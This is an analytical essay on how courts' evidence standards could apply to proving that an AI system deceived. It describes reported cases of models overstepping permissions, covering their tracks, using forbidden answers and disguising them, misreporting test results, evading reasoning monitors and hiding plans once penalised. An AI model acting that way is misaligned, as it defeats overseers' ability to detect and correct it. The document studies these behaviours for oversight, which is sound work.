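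In tests designed to induce misbehaviour, the average probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. Under OpenAI's definition, this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model broke no instruction. The model therefore failed to confess about 9% of its violations if it broke an instruction in half of the cases, or 44% if it did so in a tenth. The first is probably nearer the truth, since the tests were meant to provoke violations. The same 4.4% would be much less reassuring in ordinary use, where violations are presumably rarer.

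OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. This is plausible, but it requires deciding between error and deception, which the confession was meant to help with. A confession leaves out the violation whether the model concealed it or never noticed it. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence, from outside the confession, of what the model represented.

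One experiment gives a better reason for optimism. The researchers deliberately scored both the model's main answers and its confessions with a weak model that it could fool. The model learned to fool the scorer with its main answers, so its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. It could have learned to do the same with its confessions, but they became more honest during training, and by the end it confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than composing a false account that will satisfy a judge. Human liars often find such accounts hard to compose too, but skilful ones manage it. The researchers also trained the model with relatively little computation and data, and they call the work a proof of concept.

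Even a completely reliable confession of this kind would not settle whether the agent intended to deceive. It covers whether the answer followed its instructions, which is already clear from the log in the billing case. The developer wants to know why the agent wrote the false sentence, and there is less reason to trust a model about that. Shkolnikov's models gave unreliable explanations of their own choices, and a model scoring an explanation has no record of the true reason to check it against.

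*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that no training method that depends only on behaviour and feedback can guarantee an honest model, meaning one that reports what it believes, even if all the feedback is correct. The proof concerns training in which developers reward a model for its answers to questions, including questions about things the developers cannot observe. As long as the evaluators are right, an honest model gives the same answers as a model that reports what the evaluators would judge to be true, so the two earn identical rewards.

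Suppose a developer trains a model to report the weather, using only days when all the instruments work. This training could produce an honest model, or one that reports whatever the developer will believe after checking the instruments. If a wind gauge later jams at zero and the developer doesn't notice, the honest model reports that it is probably windy, because the other measurements suggest so. The other model reports no wind, because the developer will look at the gauge and agree. Similarly, a model trained to confess might learn to admit only what a reader of the conversation could discover.

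The theorem is about certainty, so it doesn't show that training for honesty usually fails. OpenAI's experiment with the weak scorer is some evidence that such training can work better than one might fear from the theorem. But a stronger evaluator could recognise the violations in that experiment, so the result is less informative about a model's private reasons, which no evaluator could see.

### Reasoning records and private notes

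Many models now write a reasoning record, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like a suspect's private notes, which a jury may trust more than his testimony because he did not expect anyone to read them. SuperValu's internal emails about its "stealthy" pricing were evidence of this kind.

A reasoning record is in one way better evidence than a diary. A burglar's diary only describes the burglary, but a model uses its reasoning text as it works, so the record can help produce the answer. However, the record may omit things that influenced the answer and include reasoning that did not. Researchers call a record faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer.

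*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested the faithfulness of reasoning records by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. One kind of hint mentioned that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another presented the answer as information the model had obtained without authorisation. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was there, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning record mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. The records that left it out were longer on average than the others, so lack of space does not explain the omission. The tested models are now several generations old, and the percentages are not evidence about current ones. The method is still sound because it checks whether the record includes a cause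 that is already known.

Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning in the wild is not always faithful* (2026), looked for the same problem without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then reversed the question. Some models systematically answered "yes" to both versions and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate ranged from 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks almost perfectly faithful here, although it looked very unfaithful in the experiment with hints. A reasoning record can be a good guide to how a model compares facts but a poor guide to whether it took a hint it might be expected to ignore, and evidence of intent to deceive is more like the hint case.

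A reasoning record can be useful without being faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues for testing faithfulness separately from monitorability, which is how well a reader can use the record to detect misbehaviour. Suppose the coding agent's record reads "nine tests failed, but they are probably unimportant, so I'll report success". The stated reason may be false, perhaps because the agent would have reported success whatever the failures were. A monitor would still catch the false report, and an investigator would have strong evidence that the agent had the right number, but much weaker evidence of why it misreported it.

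### GPT-6 Astra

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the model's system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning records and less likely to include incriminating information in them. When instructed to avoid detection in tests, it could sometimes evade the systems that monitor its reasoning.

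OpenAI notes that these results come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The results therefore do not show that Astra hides its reasons in ordinary work, but they do affect what an investigator may conclude from a record that mentions no plan to deceive. Such a record is good evidence that there was no plan if the model nearly always writes its plans down, but weaker evidence if the model is less likely to write down anything incriminating. An incriminating record would still count heavily against Astra, perhaps more heavily than before, although the investigator would have to rule out role-play.

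OpenAI gives no cause for the decline. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture in which a model passes its internal state through some of the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work between one written word and the next. Safety experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would take the design further, until models reasoned without writing anything a person could read. They were not necessarily claiming that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Without such a standard, an investigator might have no written reasoning to read and would have to infer intent from conduct and circumstances.

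### How training can spoil the record

A developer who finds incriminating reasoning in a model's records may be tempted to train the model not to produce it, by applying a penalty whenever a monitor detects a plan to cheat. The model can avoid the penalty by stopping cheating or by no longer writing about it. Either change looks like an improvement because the monitor detects fewer plans to cheat.

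In the 2025 paper *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks in which it could make tests pass without solving the problem. At first, the model often stated openly in its reasoning records that it intended to do this. When the researchers penalised such statements heavily, the model largely stopped making them but went on cheating.

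Similarly, a company that fined its staff for writing damaging emails would have fewer of them, but this wouldn't show that its conduct had improved. If SuperValu had adopted such a policy before it began matching prices, the word "stealthy" would probably never have appeared, and the whistleblowers would have had a much harder time proving what the company knew.

Reasoning records can become less reliable even if no one trains on them. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so a model that learns to write agreeable answers may start to write agreeable reasoning too. A developer might also run several training procedures and keep whichever yields the fewest alarming records, which would favour concealment as well as good conduct.

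An investigator who wants to rely on a reasoning record should ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised such records, and whether it used them to choose between versions of the model. Courts similarly ask who has had custody of a document.

### Courts and the polygraph

If a model's words are unreliable, an investigator might do better to measure its internal states directly. Lawyers tried this a century ago for James Frye, who had confessed to a murder in Washington and then withdrawn the confession. They wanted to call an expert who had measured changes in Frye's blood pressure during questioning and concluded that he was telling the truth. The judge excluded the evidence, and the jury convicted him.

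In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the appeals court upheld that decision. The judges accepted that courts should hear experts who reason from well-established science, but they required the underlying method to have gained "general acceptance" in its field, and the blood pressure test had not. Some states still follow *Frye*, but federal courts no longer use general acceptance as the sole test. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony, now requires experts to use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the facts.

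The polygraph, which records breathing and sweating as well as blood pressure, had little more success in court 75 years later. Edward Scheffer, an airman who worked as an undercover informant for Air Force investigators, denied during a polygraph test that he had used drugs since joining the service. The examiner found no sign of deception, but a urine sample Scheffer had given shortly before the polygraph later tested positive for methamphetamine. At his court-martial, Scheffer wanted to use the polygraph result to support his claim that he had not knowingly taken the drug, but a military rule of evidence banned all polygraph results.

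In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld the ban on polygraph evidence. Justice Thomas wrote that there was no consensus on whether polygraphs are reliable. Some studies put their accuracy at about 87%, and others found them little better than a coin toss. Even if scientists settled that dispute, they would still disagree about countermeasures, the tricks people use to produce misleading readings. Thomas also argued that deciding who is lying is the jury's job and that jurors might defer too readily to a machine, but only three other justices joined him on this. Justice Kennedy, writing for himself and three others, agreed that the ban was constitutional but doubted that it was wise, noting that the government uses polygraphs to screen its own employees.

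Kennedy's point has some force for AI systems. A developer may reasonably use an unreliable detector to choose which of a million conversations to read first, just as a security agency may use a polygraph to decide whom to interview again. But the detector's output would be a poor basis for a formal finding that a model had lied. Such a finding requires more reliability than screening does, and a developer that has found a detector helpful for screening could easily forget this.

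Physical measurements are also much better for models than for people. A polygraph detects arousal, which an innocent person may feel and a practised liar may not. An activation probe is a classifier that reads the internal numbers from which a model computes its answer. An investigator can read these numbers as often as necessary and alter them to see what happens, but someone still has to interpret them.

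### The Claude Mythos cover-ups

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, contains two of the most detailed examples. The researchers trained a network called a sparse autoencoder to express the model's internal states as combinations of many features, each meant to be active only in certain contexts. They label a feature, for example as "strategic manipulation", by examining the text that activates it.

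Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe an internal state in ordinary language. The company warns that these descriptions may include details that the state does not contain. However, if the same concept appears in the descriptions at several points in the text, Anthropic treats this as solid evidence that the model represents the concept.

Both episodes involved early versions of the model, used inside the company. In the first, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have, and called its approach "sneaky". It designed the code to disable itself afterwards, and wrote in a code comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean, which Anthropic concedes is technically plausible. But while the model ran the clean-up commands, features linked to strategic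 manipulation were active, and the verbalizer's output for the action was "cleanup to avoid detection".

In the second episode, Anthropic staff had told the model not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, the model wrote too broad a search, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that number without disclosing the source. It also widened the number's uncertainty range, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". None of the worrying features was active when the model wrote the search, which suggests it found the answer by accident. Features linked to cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion were active as the model chose the range.

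The internal readings are more useful in the first episode. The comment gave an innocent reason for removing the code, and the readings provide evidence against that reason which is missing from the model's explanation. They are roughly like an email in which an executive gives the real purpose of a transaction. In the second episode, the reasoning record already contains the plan to avoid suspicion. A feature that responds to text about avoiding suspicion should respond to that text, so its activity adds less evidence than it appears to. The two-witness rule addresses the same problem of independence. Even in the first episode, the word "sneaky" was already in the text and may have affected the readings that followed.

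### What a feature label proves

The label on a feature is a researcher's summary, and a feature with a sinister label can be active for an innocent reason. In another episode, an automated safety check had blocked the model from adding a dangerous permission setting to a script. The model acknowledged that the check was right, then left the setting out and added a note telling the user to supply it. Features labelled as evasion and secrecy were active, though the text did not mention hiding anything. But the verbalizer's output described the model as treating the request as legitimate and the note as "the right call". Anthropic concluded that the features tracked circumventing a check, but not a belief that doing so was wrong.

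This difference is fundamental to a lawyer. A person who takes someone else's umbrella, believing it is her own, also represents the act of taking it, so a detector for "taking an umbrella" would register both her and a thief. Likewise, the activity of a concealment feature while the coding agent deletes its log is some evidence that the agent represents the deletion as removing information. It does not settle whether the agent aims to keep the programmer from learning something.

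A third episode resembles the case of a nervous but innocent person who fails a polygraph test. The model was supposed to delete some files, but a bug in the training setup left it without a tool for deleting them, so it validly solved the task by emptying them instead. While it was considering this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic worried that training on this episode might teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral ones. That is a sensible precaution, but treating the guilt feature as evidence of wrongdoing would have led to a false accusation, because the model was only working around a software bug.

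A stronger reading does not always mean that bad behaviour is more likely. In one case, the model had been searching for passwords and other credentials, and the researchers artificially strengthened a feature for "unsafe and risky code". The model often stopped and refused to continue, apparently because the feature also acts as a warning. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but without refusals, because the model did not consider that approach. An active feature can therefore contribute to bad behaviour or help prevent it, and only an experiment of this kind shows which.

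To find such cases, Anthropic flagged any training transcript in which a chosen feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Staff then discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was, for example, only reading about deception or writing fiction. This rule flags about one in a hundred ordinary transcripts for each feature, so a flag alone is weak evidence. In its account of the two cover-ups, Anthropic doesn't report how often the same features are active when the model cleans up temporary files for ordinary reasons. That comparison would make the evidence much stronger.

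Another measurement shows that two methods of reading the same model can disagree. Judging mainly by the verbalizer, researchers found signs that Mythos Preview represented the conversation as a test in 7.6% of its turns in simulated conversations, but in most of those turns its text did not mention this. For example, when a simulated customer of an illegal marketplace tried to buy enriched uranium, the model refused and discussed nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer's output described a safety evaluation. In 465 transcripts of real programming work, the figure was about 0.3%.

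These results suggest that reasoning records leave out things a model represents. But a probe built for the same purpose was noisy, and its results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. The researchers had most confidence in conversations that both methods flagged, which is a kind of corroboration. Such an omission also isn't necessarily a lie. The model might well have refused to sell uranium even if it hadn't believed it was in a test, so that belief may have had no effect on the answer.

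Anthropic never rewarded or penalised the model directly based on feature activity, though it sometimes corrected training problems that the features had revealed. Training directly on feature activity would have raised the same problem as training on reasoning records, since a model might learn to behave badly in ways the features do not detect. This would in effect be a countermeasure, like those Thomas feared people might learn to use in polygraph tests.

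### Testing a detector without known lies

Testing a deception detector requires statements that are definitely deceptive and others that are definitely honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label with confidence. Whether a statement is deceptive depends on the model's beliefs and aims, which the detector is supposed to reveal.

Polygraph researchers have also struggled to find cases where the stakes are real and they know who is lying. In laboratory studies, they know because they have asked volunteers to lie about a pretend theft, but the volunteers have little to fear. The fear is genuine in a real investigation, but the examiner may never learn who lied unless somebody confesses.

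Experiments on models are often closer to the pretend theft. A model trained to be honest doesn't lie readily, so researchers put it in a fictional role that calls for lying. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether the model then intends to deceive anyone or is following an instruction to play a character. Their examples include scenarios from MASK, the test that compares a model's neutral answers with those it gives under pressure. MASK is meant to measure how often a model lies overall, but other researchers have used its individual answers as labelled examples of deception. A detector that does well on them may have learned to recognise role-play rather than deception.

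A prompt can also change what the model represents as true. An answer that contradicts the model's earlier one may then be sincere, and a researcher who labels it a lie would be training or testing the detector on a mislabeled example. A researcher may also miss a deceptive statement and label it "honest".

Several workarounds exist, and Smith and colleagues consider them useful but insufficient:

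- Researchers can try to detect statements that the model represents as false, without asking whether it meant to mislead.
- They can label examples from the reasoning records, on the basis that a model which writes down a plan to deceive probably has one.
- They can train a model to deceive, so that they know what its training rewarded.
- They can collect cases that occur naturally, outside constructed tests.
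- They can hope that a detector developed on simple lies will also work on complicated ones.

The first of these is more promising for a legal finding than for Smith and colleagues' purpose, which is to detect when a capable model is secretly working against its developers. A detector of mere falsehood is too broad for that. In the billing case, a probe that reliably showed that the agent internally represented nine failures as it wrote "all 214 tests pass" would be very valuable evidence of knowledge, even if it revealed nothing about the agent's aim.

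Smith and colleagues think labels taken from reasoning records are a reasonable choice for current models but may not be enough for future ones. Astra shows how this could happen. If a model is less likely to write down incriminating reasoning, researchers who use its reasoning records to label its answers will mark some deceptive answers as honest. A detector that correctly flagged those answers would look inaccurate, and the researchers might reject it in favour of one that had learned to miss the deception the records omit. The chosen detector would then agree with the reasoning records but not be independent of them.

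When researchers deliberately train a model to deceive, they know how it came to do so, but its motive may still be unclear. Some have built models that misbehave only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Later work suggests that such a model may be acting on something like a reflex, which makes it a doubtful stand-in for one that deceives because it has worked out what its listener will conclude. A lie detector's high score on such models would therefore not justify much confidence in its results for the coding agent, whose false report had no trigger phrase.

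### Proposed Rule 707

American judges have been considering proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which would apply Rule 702's reliability standards for expert testimony to an AI system's output when a party offers it without an expert. Unlike Military Rule of Evidence 707, which kept out Scheffer's polygraph result, the federal proposal would not ban any evidence outright. It is meant to stop a party from avoiding Rule 702 by having a technician print out a machine's conclusion.

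Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has advanced slowly. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee responsible voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, and the public could comment until February 2026. Some comments called the draft too broad because it might cover ordinary location data and surveillance footage. In its May 2026 report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) did not recommend adopting the rule. The members revised the text and decided to consult technical experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

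The consultation took place in Boston on October 15, 2026. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that the panelists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that officials were moving towards shelving the project by November 3. Rule 707 is therefore not law and may never become law.

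The revised draft is still a useful guide to what judges would want to know about a deception detector. Under it, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, and could use other proof only in exceptional circumstances. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules suggests in its draft note that judges consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude them, unless validation studies show a low error rate.

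A deception probe would do poorly on validation for the reasons Smith and colleagues give. A developer might be able to show a low error rate on role-played lies, but the other side would answer that the case concerns a programming agent reporting on a test log. Rule 707 would probably make little difference to this argument if it took effect, because nobody is likely to offer a probe reading without an expert to interpret it, and Rule 702 already applies to that expert.

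A model's confession might reach a jury without having to meet either the hearsay rule or proposed Rule 707. The hearsay rule normally keeps out statements made outside court, so that the other side can cross-examine whoever made them. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks this rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Rule 707 would cover only output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a witness, and "I reported success although nine tests had failed" is not obviously an expert opinion. In its draft note, the committee recommends considering a warning to jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong. For a model's confession, a judge could also require substantial independent evidence that the confession is trustworthy, similar to the requirement in *Opper*.

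## How strong the evidence must be against innocent explanations

An investigator can rarely rule out every innocent explanation for a false statement. The coding agent's report that all 214 tests passed could be an honest mistake, even though the agent may have deleted its log and a copy of it may give the right number of failures when asked neutrally. Whether such evidence proves deceit depends on how convinced the decision-maker must be, how they treat rival explanations, and which side loses if doubt remains.

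### Three standards, no official percentages

English courts apply the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities, even to fraud. Clear and convincing evidence is a standard between that and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court has described it as evidence that makes a claim highly probable.

The standards differ because some mistakes are worse than others. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a man challenged his indefinite commitment to a mental hospital. The Supreme Court reasoned that the two sides in a dispute over money should share the risk of error about equally, but that someone who may lose his liberty should bear less of it. It therefore required at least clear and convincing evidence to commit him.

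English judges don't raise the civil standard of proof for a serious allegation, but they consider how likely the allegation was to be true before they saw the evidence. In *Re B* (2008), a child protection case, Baroness Hale gave the example of an animal seen in Regent's Park, which contains London's zoo. On the grass where people walk their dogs, the animal is more likely to be a dog than a lion, but next to the lions' enclosure with the door open, it may well be a lion. Similarly, if deceit is a rare cause of false test reports, an investigator needs stronger evidence to conclude that a particular report was deceitful than if deceit were common.

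Courts have not fixed percentages for the two higher standards of proof. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein published estimates from judges in his New York district. Those who gave a number put clear and convincing evidence between 60 and 75%, and proof beyond reasonable doubt between 76 and 95%. One judge's threshold for proof beyond reasonable doubt was therefore barely higher than another's for clear and convincing evidence.

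### The likeliest explanation may still be wrong

An investigator might think there is a 40% chance that the agent's report was deceitful, a 25% chance that the agent misread the log, a 20% chance that it wrote the customary line without checking, and a 15% chance of innocent sycophancy. Deceit is the most likely explanation, but there is a 60% chance that the report was not deceitful. A court that compares deceit with each alternative separately could therefore reach a different result from one that compares it with all the alternatives combined.

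American judges compare explanations early in securities fraud cases, when they decide whether shareholders have alleged facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), shareholders accused the chief executive of a network equipment maker of misleading them about demand for its products. The appeals court had asked only whether the allegations could support an inference of fraud. The U.S. Supreme Court held that judges must also weigh innocent explanations. The inference of scienter "need not be irrefutable", but it must be cogent and at least as compelling as any plausible opposing inference. The vote was 8–1, and judges must consider all the allegations together, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2007).

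Under this test, the shareholders' lawsuit can go ahead even if fraud is only as likely as an innocent explanation. Justice Scalia objected that if a jade falcon were stolen from a room that only A and B could enter, nobody could call the inference that B was the thief "strong". But a one in two chance would be an excellent reason to search B's house, and the *Tellabs* test applies only to whether a lawsuit may go ahead. At trial the shareholders must still prove that fraud is more likely than not. Read literally, the test would let the coding-agent case proceed with a 40% chance that the agent intended to deceive, because no other single explanation is as likely.

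The 2011 patent case *Therasense v. Becton Dickinson* set a much stricter test for a final finding of intent to deceive. Abbott wanted to patent a blood sugar test strip that worked without a protective membrane. One of its older patents said such a membrane was used "optionally, but preferably". Abbott told the American patent office that a skilled reader would have taken this to mean that the membrane was necessary for testing whole blood. It did not mention that it had earlier given European officials a different account of the same words. The trial judge found that Abbott had meant to deceive the office.

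The federal appeals court that hears patent cases set aside that finding. It held that intent to deceive must be "the single most reasonable inference" from the evidence, and that the accuser must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. If the evidence supports several reasonable inferences, a judge may not find intent. The court was partly worried about the penalty, since deceiving the patent office can make an entire patent unenforceable. The test can still be met. When the case went back, the trial judge applied it and again found that Abbott had meant to deceive.

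### The only reasonable inference

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, has an even stricter test for genocide. Genocide requires intent to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and governments seldom announce that intent. According to *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (Martin, 2026), the ICJ demands "fully conclusive" evidence. If no general plan has been convincingly shown, the court infers intent from a pattern of conduct only when no other inference is reasonable. Martin points out that debates about genocide often confuse this rule of inference with the standard of proof, and confuse both with the question of whether intent means purpose or knowledge.

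In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica, but it did not hold Serbia responsible for committing it. In 2015 it dismissed the genocide claims that Croatia and Serbia had made against each other. In May 2026, Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* described the court's rules of evidence as designed to make findings of genocide rare.

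On November 19, 2026, the International Court of Justice found for the first time, by nine votes to six, that a state had committed genocide. The case, *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, concerned the Myanmar military's "clearance operations" against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2016 and 2017. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh, and the judges accepted that the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths.

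Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) reports that the judges kept the "only reasonable inference" test but clarified it in two ways. First, a state can intend to destroy a group while also pursuing other aims, such as fighting insurgents, which Myanmar said it had been doing. Second, the judges did not require one rigid pattern of conduct. They considered discrimination, hate speech, sexual violence, attacks on children and the burning of villages together, including acts that would not be genocide by themselves.

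The International Court of Justice also tested Myanmar's alternative explanations against the evidence. Its president, Yuji Iwasawa, said the execution of men and boys, the targeting of children and babies, and attacks on fleeing civilians were "not consistent with an intent to conduct counterinsurgency operations" (The Rio Times, *World Court Rules Myanmar Committed Genocide*, 2026). The majority thought the scale and methods of the violence also went beyond what an intention to punish the population could explain (Mail & Guardian, *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling*, 2026).

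The six dissenting judges accepted the test but not the result. The lawyer Marko Milanovic explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that they thought the evidence, even if fully proven, left other reasonable inferences open. His longer analysis, EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), concludes that the strict test survives but that the majority assessed the evidence substantially more flexibly than in earlier cases. He considers this legitimate on the whole. Cohen and Shany's *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) is more critical, arguing that the new approach makes it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

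Fifteen judges applied the same test to the same record and split almost evenly, because the test doesn't define when an alternative explanation is reasonable. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, argues that courts need a method for checking whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation and whether that explanation would exclude the intent in question.

The second check would prevent a common mistake about AI systems, which is to treat a possible motive for deceit as an alternative to deceit. If the coding agent misread the log, it did not deceive anyone, so misreading is a real alternative. Wanting to finish quickly or to please the programmer does not rule out deceit, because the agent could have lied for either reason.

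| Test | What the accuser must show | Stage | Result at 40% deceit, with the best rival at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tellabs* | Scienter is at least as compelling as any plausible opposing inference | Before the parties exchange evidence | Probably passes |
| Balance of probabilities | Deceit is more likely than not | Final finding | Fails |
| *Therasense* | Deceit is the single most reasonable inference, by clear and convincing evidence | Final finding | Fails |
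| ICJ | Intent is the only reasonable inference, on fully conclusive evidence | Final finding | Fails |

### The coding agent in numbers

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. An investigator can start with the odds of deceit before seeing the evidence, then multiply them by the likelihood ratio for each piece. All the figures in this example are invented to show how the calculation works.

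Suppose that one false test report in 20 is deceitful, so the prior odds of deceit are 1 to 19. The investigator then finds three pieces of evidence:

- A copy of the agent, taken from before the report, gives the right number of failures when asked neutrally. This happens in 90% of deceitful cases and 30% of innocent ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.
- The false report disappears when the recipient already has the log. This happens in 60% of deceitful cases and 10% of innocent ones, a ratio of 6.
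- The agent concealed something, in this case by deleting the log. This happens in 40% of deceitful cases and 5% of innocent ones, a ratio of 8.

If the three are independent, meaning that within each group one makes the others no more or less likely, the odds are

(1/19) × 3 × 6 × 8 = 144/19,

or about 7.6 to 1. That is a probability of about 88%.

But the last two pieces of evidence may have a common innocent cause. Suppose a clean-up routine deletes the log before the agent writes its report, and leaves it with a summary that omits the failures. The deletion would look like concealment. If the programmer had already pasted the log into the conversation, the agent could read the total there and report it correctly. A copy of the agent from before the clean-up would also answer correctly.

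Because of such cases, suppose that among innocent agents that delete the log, 40% also stop making the false report when the recipient has it, instead of 10%. Both pieces of evidence then appear together in 2% of innocent cases (40% of 5%) and still in 24% of deceitful ones (60% of 40%). Together they have a likelihood ratio of 12 rather than 48. The odds fall to

(1/19) × 3 × 12 = 36/19,

and the probability to about 65%. The same calculation for 40,000 false reports looks like this:

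| | Deceitful | Innocent | Share deceitful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All false reports | 2,000 | 38,000 | 5% |
| Reports with all three pieces of evidence, if independent | 432 | 57 | 88% |
| Reports with all three, if the last two overlap | 432 | 228 | 65% |

A California prosecutor made this error in *People v. Collins* (1968). He multiplied together the supposed frequencies of a couple's characteristics, including a beard, a moustache and a partly yellow car, to get a 1 in 12 million chance that another couple would match. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction, partly because nobody had shown that the frequencies were right and partly because the characteristics were not independent, since many men with beards also have moustaches.

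Either result would meet the balance of probabilities standard. A figure of 88% would satisfy every judge in Weinstein's survey who put a number on clear and convincing evidence, but 65% would satisfy only some of them. They would also disagree about whether 88% was enough for a criminal conviction.

The tests for competing inferences are harder to express as percentages. At a 65% probability of deceit, *Therasense* would probably prevent a finding of deceit, because the clean-up routine is a reasonable explanation that fits all the evidence. At 88%, the result would depend on how the remaining 12% was divided. Deceit might be the only reasonable inference if that 12% consisted of five far-fetched possibilities, but not if nearly all of it came from one documented software fault.

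The prior odds can matter even more than the overlap. The two results fall to about 59% and 27% if only one false report in 100 is deceitful, and rise to about 97% and 90% if one in five is. A developer could estimate the prior from past investigations, but if investigators based their conclusions on the same three kinds of evidence, the estimate would reflect any mistakes they made in weighing it.

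The ratios are also sensitive to the assumed rates. If innocent agents delete their logs in 15% of cases instead of 5%, the ratio for concealment falls below 3, and even the calculation that assumes independence gives a probability of only about 72%. A developer can measure that rate by checking how often agents delete their logs after reporting correctly, which would be more useful than arguing about how suspicious a deletion looks.

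### Why a pause may need less proof

Once investigators have a probability, they still have to decide what to do with it. Let p be the probability of deceit, C_false the cost of wrongly finding deceit, and C_missed the cost of failing to find it. A finding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because it does harm only if the model was innocent. Making no finding has an expected cost of p × C_missed. The finding is the better choice when

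p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

If wrongly finding intent to deceive is as bad as wrongly finding none, the probability threshold for finding intent is 50%, the same as the ordinary civil standard. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, his ratio gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%.

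The same probability can therefore justify one response and not another. Suppose that permanently withdrawing the coding agent if it is innocent would do four times as much harm as keeping it if it is deceitful. The threshold for withdrawal is then an 80% probability of deceit, so the company should withdraw the agent at 88% but not at 65%. Suppose also that missing a deception would do nine times as much harm as a needless one-week pause. The threshold for the pause is then 10%. The neutral question alone raises the probability of deceit from 5% to about 14%, so the company should pause the agent before it has any other evidence.

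A pause usually does less harm than a finding of deceit because the company can reverse the pause. It also gives investigators time to run an experiment that would distinguish the remaining explanations. In the example, they could disable the clean-up routine and run the agent again. If the agent still reported that all the tests had passed, the clean-up would no longer explain the false report.

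International law already sets different thresholds for these decisions. According to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the judges required fully conclusive evidence that Myanmar had committed genocide. For its failures to prevent and punish genocide, they required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the claim. A state's duty to investigate begins much earlier, once there are reasonable grounds for suspicion. Its duty to prevent genocide begins when it is aware, or should normally have been aware, of a serious risk, so it can't wait for conclusive proof before acting.

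Evidence collected under a lower standard may still be useful for a stricter one. A United Nations fact-finding mission had asked only whether there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that abuses had occurred. Milanovic explains in the second part of his EJIL: Talk! analysis that the ICJ treated the mission's findings with some caution but considered its methods rigorous. The judges gave no weight to other bodies' legal conclusions. A regulator could treat an outside inquiry into an AI system in much the same way, relying on its account of what the system did without adopting its description of the conduct as deceptive.

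Low thresholds lead to unnecessary pauses. When the probability of deceit is 14%, about six in seven pauses would be unnecessary as responses to deceit. A company that had to pause so often might stop asking its agents neutral questions. It would also be estimating its own lost revenue, which it could easily overestimate. An independent body could set the threshold in advance, but it would still need the company's information about what a pause costs.

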